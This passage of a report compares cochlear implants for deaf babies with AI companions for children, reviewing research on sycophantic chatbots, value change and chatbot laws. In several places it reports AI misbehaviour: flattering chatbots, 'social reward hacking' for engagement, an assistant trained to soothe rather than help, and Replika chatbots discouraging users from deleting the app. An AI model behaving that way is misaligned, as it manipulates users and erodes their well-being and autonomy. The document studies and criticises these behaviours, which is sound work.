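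This experiment had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

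Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. People assigned to a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times, and another group did not use one. The table compares people given a flattering chatbot with people given a neutral one.

| Outcome | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale |
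| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Willingness to accept that one might be wrong | No clear difference |

These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Still, people like being agreed with. Another 500 participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

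### What is known about children?

Much less is known about children, because the evidence comes mainly from surveys taken at a single point in time. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said it would be hard to go without it for a month, compared with 20% of all children who used it. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may turn to AI, or that AI may be replacing healthier ways of coping. These explanations can't be distinguished with a survey like this.

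Some findings suggest that children could be easier to influence than adults. Only 35% of the American children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Ofcom reports that 40% of British teenagers who use AI would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person. In the political experiments with adults, AI outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew less about the issue, and children know less about most issues. But it is only an inference that AI would change a child's opinions more than an adult's, or for longer. Children also have parents and teachers who can contradict a chatbot, and 73% of those surveyed would first ask a trusted adult about their health or body.

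Other fears draw on older research. The idea that chatbots take the place of friends comes partly from studies of social media, and the distinction between liking and wanting comes from studies of motivation and addiction. These studies are good reasons to look for similar effects in children, but they don't show that a child who talks to a chatbot every evening will grow up wanting different things.

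### Is there a sensitive period for values?

No one has shown a sensitive period during which AI can permanently set a child's values or way of forming attachments. Severe neglect in early childhood can have lasting effects on how children bond with other people, but a child with attentive parents and a talking toy is in a very different situation. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that values can change throughout life, which makes it less likely that any such period would close as firmly as the one for hearing.

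To find a sensitive period, researchers would have to compare people who started using AI at different ages, after the same length of use, and check whether those who started later were affected less. Sharma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for implants. It is too early to do the same for AI and adult values, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a child who started talking to it at three is still in primary school. A sensitive period could therefore exist that no one has yet been able to observe.

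### Evidence of benefit

Changing people's minds can also be good for them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs, so the result depends on what the system is told to do.

AI can also expose people to opposing views. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own political position with a chatbot softened their attitudes immediately. People who had to argue against their own side may have become better at seeing the other side's perspective later, but this finding is exploratory. The researchers also discarded 27% of the completed first-session responses for poor quality.

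The survey of parents of young children measured only parents' opinions about AI's effect on learning. Of those whose child had used AI, 23% thought it had mostly helped the child understand schoolwork, 5% thought it had mostly harmed understanding, and 55% saw no effect. Parents may not notice what a child has learned, or may credit AI with progress the child would have made anyway. Test scores from a controlled trial would be much better evidence.

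AI might be particularly useful to some disabled children, for example by letting them rehearse a conversation as often as they like. In the Common Sense Media survey, 47% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who did not find it hard at all. Children who struggled to concentrate were also more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week. Some of these children will have been disabled, but the survey measured how much they used AI, not whether it helped them.

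### How this compares with research on implants

Researchers have followed implanted children for far longer than anyone has followed AI users.

| | Research on implanted children | Research on AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Longest follow-up | Ten years or more, sometimes into adulthood | About a year |
| Comparison groups | Hearing children, or children implanted at other ages | Randomly assigned groups in most experiments, but no non-users in the year-long study |
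| Main outcomes | Language tests with known averages for each age | Different questionnaires in different studies |
| People lost to follow-up | About 15% in the study of long-term implant use | 63% in the year-long study of Character.AI |

Researchers can easily assign adults to different chatbots at random, but no one has randomly assigned babies to early or late implants. The AI research can therefore show much more clearly what caused a change, at least over a few weeks.

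Researchers have no agreed outcomes for judging changes in what people want. They can tell that a six-year-old's vocabulary is behind, but there is no normal score for how much a teenager should care about success or want company from a chatbot. They can therefore measure a change in someone's values without knowing whether the person is better or worse off. The figures so far also don't show whether people would have approved of the change beforehand or were glad of it afterwards.

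Existing studies of children do not establish how AI affects what they come to want. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey, but with new children each year, so it will show trends but not how any one child changes. Ofcom's *Media habits (children)* describes a project, running since 2014, that interviews 21 children every year about their media habits and attitudes. Interviews like these could reveal changes that a questionnaire would miss, but 21 children are too few to separate the effects of AI from those of growing up.

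A longer study would also have to account for how quickly AI changes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a model from November 2024. An implanted child usually keeps the same internal device for years, but a child who starts using a chatbot at eight may have used a dozen models by eighteen. To know what had influenced the child, researchers would need to record which models the child used and how each one behaved.

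## Which lessons from implants carry over to AI, and what would they require?

Parents can give a child a cochlear implant or an AI companion before the child can judge either one, and both can influence how the child later judges them. The two differ greatly in most other ways. Howard writes about implants and Carroll and colleagues write about AI, but neither compares the two, so the comparison below, its verdicts and the five requirements drawn from it are inferences, not published findings.

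| Question | Implant for a deaf baby | AI companion for a young child | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a window close? | Yes, for hearing and for a first language | Nobody has found one for values or attachment | No |
| What does waiting cost? | Easy speech, if the child has no useful hearing | Probably little for most children | Only for some disabled children |
| Who decides, and who profits? | Parents decide, and the maker sells a device | Parents may allow it, but a company decides how it behaves and profits if the child stays | Partly |
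| Is the aim agreed? | Partly | No | Yes, with more force |
| Does the device adapt to win approval? | No, a clinician tunes it for hearing | It can, if developers train it on approval | No, AI needs an extra safeguard |
| Can people without it still object? | Yes, Deaf adults have | Yes, for now | Yes |

### Timing

Parents of a profoundly deaf baby have a reason to choose an implant before the child can decide, because a brain that has gone years without sound responds poorly to one. There is no known equivalent for AI. A child who first talks to an AI companion at twelve can probably learn to use it as well as one who started at six, and can also say whether they want it. Parents therefore need a good reason to start a child on a companion early, whereas with an implant they need one to wait for years.

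If researchers found a sensitive period for values, it would strengthen the case for waiting. A deaf baby needs language, and an implant can help provide it during the years when it does the most good. No child needs an AI companion to develop typically, so if children were unusually open to influence during some period, that would be a reason to keep companions away from them until it ended.

A child who can't speak might use an AI system to turn a few words or pictures into sentences, and could miss years of conversation by waiting. That child's situation is much closer to the deaf baby's. Waiting could also leave a child out if all their classmates have AI companions, but this problem comes from other families' choices and would shrink if those families waited too.

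### Who decides, and what for

Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else. Parents normally have that authority, but an AI company doesn't. Howard also points out that it is hard to predict whether people will welcome a favour from someone who has no suitable relationship to them. For example, John may be glad if his friends throw him a surprise party, but perhaps not if his FedEx driver does.

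A parent can approve an AI companion, but the company can then change how it behaves, and the parent will not have assessed the new version. Implant makers have commercial interests too, and MED-EL ran the study that supported its own approval. But an implant maker has much less to gain from an extra hour of listening than a company funded by advertising has from an extra hour of chat. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions may lose money on its heaviest users, though it still wants them to renew.

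People disagree about the aim of an implant, with some measuring success by speech and others by access to any language. Howard adds that later surgery could sometimes be more successful by the second measure, if early surgery would have kept the child from signing. Still, researchers can test both speech and signing. With an AI companion, the parents may want reading practice, the child a friend and the company a renewed subscription. Whoever evaluates the companion should choose the measure of success before seeing the results, because otherwise they could call almost any outcome a success.

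### Adaptation and outside critics

The most important difference between the two technologies is that training a chatbot on approval can shape it to make people want to use it. An audiologist adjusts an implant to help the child hear better, and nothing in the device adjusts itself to make the child want to wear it. When adults with implants are glad to have them, their gladness is imperfect evidence because they are attached to the lives they have. An AI user's gladness has the same weakness, and the developers may also have trained the system to produce it.

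In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain why this attachment may deepen. People tend to feel they are in a relationship when each side affects the other, nobody else could take the other's place, and each meeting builds on earlier ones. A chatbot that remembers its user and adapts to them can give all three impressions. The same flexibility also lets a company correct a harmful companion overnight, whereas replacing a poorly designed implant requires another operation.

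Deaf adults without implants could challenge the enthusiasm for implants in 1991 because they knew from experience what a childhood without one was like. Most adults today likewise remember a childhood without AI companions, although the world was different then. In thirty years, few such people may be left. If everyone uses companions by then, researchers will also have no non-users to compare them with. They therefore have a reason to interview and follow families who decline companions now.

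### Is it wrong to shape a child's preferences at all?

Parents choose a child's school and bedtime stories, and both affect what the child comes to want. If forming someone's preferences were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to raise or teach a child. An objection to AI companions therefore can't rest on influence alone. That doesn't make every influence acceptable, and a company can't justify its influence the way a parent can unless it also takes on a parent's responsibilities.

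Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates the music.
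- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

All three end up with the same harmless taste for jazz. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he chose it and could have stopped or redirected it at any point, which Elsa could not do. Finley's case is less clear. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to like jazz, and the recommender served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

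Much of what happens to a baby would fail this test if taken literally, because a baby can't steer the process of getting an implant or learning a first language. Ammann offers the test as a starting point and hopes to check it against cases from parenting and education. It could be adapted for children by asking whether an influence leaves the child better able to question that influence later, though this goes beyond Ammann's proposal. Learning to read would easily pass the adapted test, while an AI companion that discourages a child from asking other people for advice would fail it.

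The test also rules out some changes that people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could back out. That is a serious drawback in the thought experiment, but a company that wants to change children's values rarely has a reason as good as world peace.

Another view is that influence is acceptable if it works through reasons the person can assess. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues would let an AI system use sound arguments, such as evidence-based health advice, to help someone change if that person wants the help. But people can't always assess the reasons they receive. In the British persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims often swayed adults, and a six-year-old is even less likely to spot such claims.

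Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues are most concerned with what they call "social reward hacking". A system does this when it uses social cues, such as flattery or affection, to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They describe three conflicts within the user, each linked to a basic psychological need:

| Conflict | Need at stake |
|---|---|
| What the person wants now against what will help them later | Competence, or the ability to master things |
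| The person's own choices against choices the system has influenced | Autonomy |
| Company from AI against company from other people | Relatedness, or a sense of belonging |

This approach suits young children better than Ammann's, because an adult can check whether a child is learning to do things and has friends, even if the child can't yet direct their own development. It is less helpful when two needs conflict. An AI companion might comfort a lonely child but also make it easier to avoid classmates, and the essay leaves open how to balance the two needs.

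### Compare all the futures open to the child

Howard's rule about future gladness and regret applies to choosing between designs as well as to deciding whether to use a product. A company planning an AI companion with a long memory could compare it with one that keeps no memory between conversations, with a simple reading tutor and with no product at all. If children would probably be glad of any of these options, their gladness is not a reason to choose the version the company wants to sell.

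Carroll and colleagues' rule, ParetoUD, gives every possible future self a veto, so it often gives no answer except inaction, as in the case of Stevie's implant. They suggest that developers in that position may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a talking toy, but too cautious for a treatment that someone badly needs.

Both rules also leave out the effects on other people. In Howard's example, John would enjoy a surprise party even though it spoils the dinner his husband had planned, so John's gladness doesn't settle whether his friends should throw it. Likewise, a child may be glad to have an AI companion while a neighbour's child loses a playmate.

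To meet this requirement, a company would have to test simpler products it may not want to sell, and the tests would delay release. The comparison would still be worthwhile because it would stop the company from treating satisfied users as proof that it chose well.

### Do not count approval the system produced

Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, who keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, but her satisfaction doesn't prove that the assistant served her.

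A regulator who took this requirement too far could end up ignoring users. Hearing people have often explained away Deaf adults' contentment, and it would be just as easy to dismiss a teenager who says a chatbot helped them through a bad year. It would be better to look for approval that the system had less opportunity to influence. Researchers could ask people what they want before they start using the product and again after several weeks without it. They could also randomly assign some users to a version not trained on ratings.

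None of these measures is neutral. A person's earlier wishes may be worse than their later ones, and someone who has just given up a companion may simply miss it. But doing well on all of them is much better evidence for a product than a high rating from current users. A company that acted on the results would probably lose some engagement, as the penalised recommender did in the simulation.

### Keep an alternative in working order

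A deaf child who signs as well as using an implant still has a language if the device fails. For a child with an AI companion, the equivalent is having friends to talk to, adults to ask, and enough practice at being bored or settling an argument to manage without it. Both fallbacks need regular use. A child won't be fluent in sign if the parents start signing only when the implant fails, and a teenager who has always taken problems to a chatbot may find it hard to start taking them to a friend.

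Users also have to be able to leave. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues report that chatbots from Replika, a companion service, have directly discouraged people from deleting the app. Users of companion services have described heartbreak after a change in the rules on sexual content, and grief when a service closed. Companies could let people take their records with them and stop chatbots from pleading with users who want to quit. They could also add friction, for example by having the companion suggest that a child try a problem alone first.

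This requirement is least helpful to the children who most need it, since it is little use telling a lonely child to rely on friends. Someone also has to pay for alternatives such as youth clubs, and AI companies are unlikely to volunteer. There is little evidence so far that chatbots displace human relationships, so keeping an alternative is a precaution. But it is a fairly safe one, because a child benefits from friends and trusted adults even if the companion turns out to be harmless.

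### Give affected people a say, including those who stopped

The FDA first approved implants for children without formally consulting any organisation of deaf people. An AI company could make a similar mistake by consulting only its current users, because people who have quit may know more about the product's faults.

Children who use AI have no equivalent of the National Association of the Deaf, and people who have stopped using a chatbot have little reason to form one. Businesses are better organised. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition opposed an early version of a bill on children's chatbots unless legislators amended it. The coalition praised the legislature as a place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", but children and former users still need someone to represent them there.

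Families did influence the bill. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents supported it. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the bill worked with families and children's advocates throughout. Bereaved parents know about the worst harm a chatbot can be involved in. They are less likely to know about slow changes in what an otherwise healthy child wants, so a consultation should also include families who have not lost a child.

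Consultation can also go wrong if one group claims to speak for everyone. Deaf organisations did not represent all people with hearing loss, and a former user who hated an AI companion can't speak for a disabled child who depends on one, so a right to be heard is easier to defend than a veto. Companies would have to find former users, pay people for their time and publish a response to what they said. This would cost a large company little compared with developing the product.

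### Follow users for years and publish the results

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues want researchers to study real people using AI in everyday settings, because much of the existing evidence comes from single sessions. Research on implants shows that people who give theirs up may do so only after a decade or more of use, so studies of AI need to follow users for years.

Frequent changes of model would make it hard to attribute effects to a particular version, but researchers could still use a long study to find out whether children who grow up with AI companions differ from those who don't. Privacy is a more serious problem, because researchers may want to read what a child told a chatbot to learn how it affected them, and a ten-year archive of a child's secrets could itself do harm. An independent body could instead keep only short questionnaires and records of which models the child used.

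The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the California bill, projected "major costs" every year for a public report on companies' audits. Following thousands of children would be much more complex and would cost more. Companies could share the cost through a levy, but they shouldn't choose the research questions or decide which results to publish.

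### A companion from the age of six

Suppose parents give their six-year-old daughter an AI companion. It remembers her dog's name and what frightened her last week, and it is always available to talk. Its developer trains it partly on her ratings of its answers. By nine, she prefers it to a classmate who argues with her. When she is eleven, her parents suggest that she stop using it, but she gets so upset that they drop the idea. At sixteen, she says she is glad they gave it to her.

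Her parents can't justify their choice just because she is glad they made it. She might have been just as glad to grow up without the companion, and ten years of talking to it have helped to form the person who now approves of it. They would learn more by asking for her reasons. If she says the companion helped her to read and gave her the courage to join a drama club, other people can check those benefits. But if she says that nobody else understands her, her parents can't tell from that answer whether the companion met a need or helped to create it.

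Ammann's test gives different results at different ages. At six, the child could not direct how the companion shaped her interests, and at eleven her distress made it hard for the family to stop using it. By sixteen she might be able to change its settings, take a month off or move to another product. If she can't do any of these without great distress, she has little control over its influence, however much she likes it.

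Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues cite research linking excessive praise to a risk of narcissism in children. That research looked at praise from people, so it doesn't show that a flattering chatbot has the same effect. It is still a reason to ask the company whether the companion ever tells a child she is wrong.

The parents of this six-year-old have good reason to wait. They lose little by waiting because she could easily start using a companion later, whereas stopping might be hard. There is no proof that a companion would harm her, and many children may use one without trouble, but nobody has yet followed a child from six to sixteen with a companion like this. If the parents want help with her reading, they could choose a tutor program that keeps to the subject and doesn't present itself as a friend.

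The answer could be different for a child who can't speak and for whom the system is the only practical way to hold a conversation. Waiting would deprive her of something she needs now, so her parents should probably go ahead. But they would have even more reason to keep using another way of communicating, such as signs or a picture board, in case the company closes or changes the product.

### The safeguards in force in December 2026

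Few existing rules deal with what children come to want. Most aim to prevent deception, sexual content or self-harm.

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Requirement it meets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding since February 2025 | Part of the rule on approval, in cases of serious harm |
| California's SB 243 | Binding since January 2026 | None in full, though some crisis data will be public from 2027 |
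| California's Adam's Law | Signed, but not yet in effect | Parts of the rules on approval, alternatives and published follow-up |
| UNICEF's guidance on AI and children | Voluntary | A say for affected people, if companies follow it |
| Companies' age limits | Set by each company | None, though they can delay a child's first use |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans cover distorting effects as well as intentions, which matters because training can produce manipulation nobody planned. But both apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so either would be hard to apply to a chatbot whose user gradually comes to prefer its company to a classmate's.

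California's rules are more specific. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Every operator must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Operators that know a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours during continuing use, remind them to take a break.

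These protections would do little for the six-year-old. The operator may not know her age if she uses a parent's account. If she talked to the companion for an hour a day until she was sixteen, she would spend about 3,650 hours with it and might never see a reminder to take a break. From July 2027 operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services, and the state must publish data from the reports. That data won't show how a companion affects a child who is never in crisis.

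Adam's Law goes much further. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most new duties starting that July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They can rely on an age signal from a phone's operating system, but under the draft rules for web users, asking people to state their own age would not be enough. Operators that exclude children will be exempt from most of the other duties.

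The Office of Senator Steve Padilla lists several provisions that bear on preference shaping. Operators may be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, or against emotionally manipulative replies that encourage a child to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from friends and family. By default, children will have time limits, no notifications and limits on how much the chatbot remembers between conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. Independent auditors will send their findings to the state's Attorney General.

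These provisions address ways a companion could win a child's approval or crowd out other people. They don't require a company to compare its product with simpler ones or to consult former users. Before releasing a new chatbot, operators will have to assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, loss of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot could greatly change what a child wants without causing any of these harms. The audits will check whether operators obey the law but won't track how children turn out ten years later.

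The law has unusually wide support, including from OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A year earlier, the governor vetoed a stricter bill (Associated Press, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*). That bill would have kept chatbots from everyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

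UNICEF asks governments and companies to include children in designing AI that affects them. This comes closest to giving affected people a say, but it isn't binding. Some companies have set their own limits. Character.AI, for example, stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations in November 2025. A voluntary age limit like this works only if the company can tell how old its users are, and the company can later lift it.
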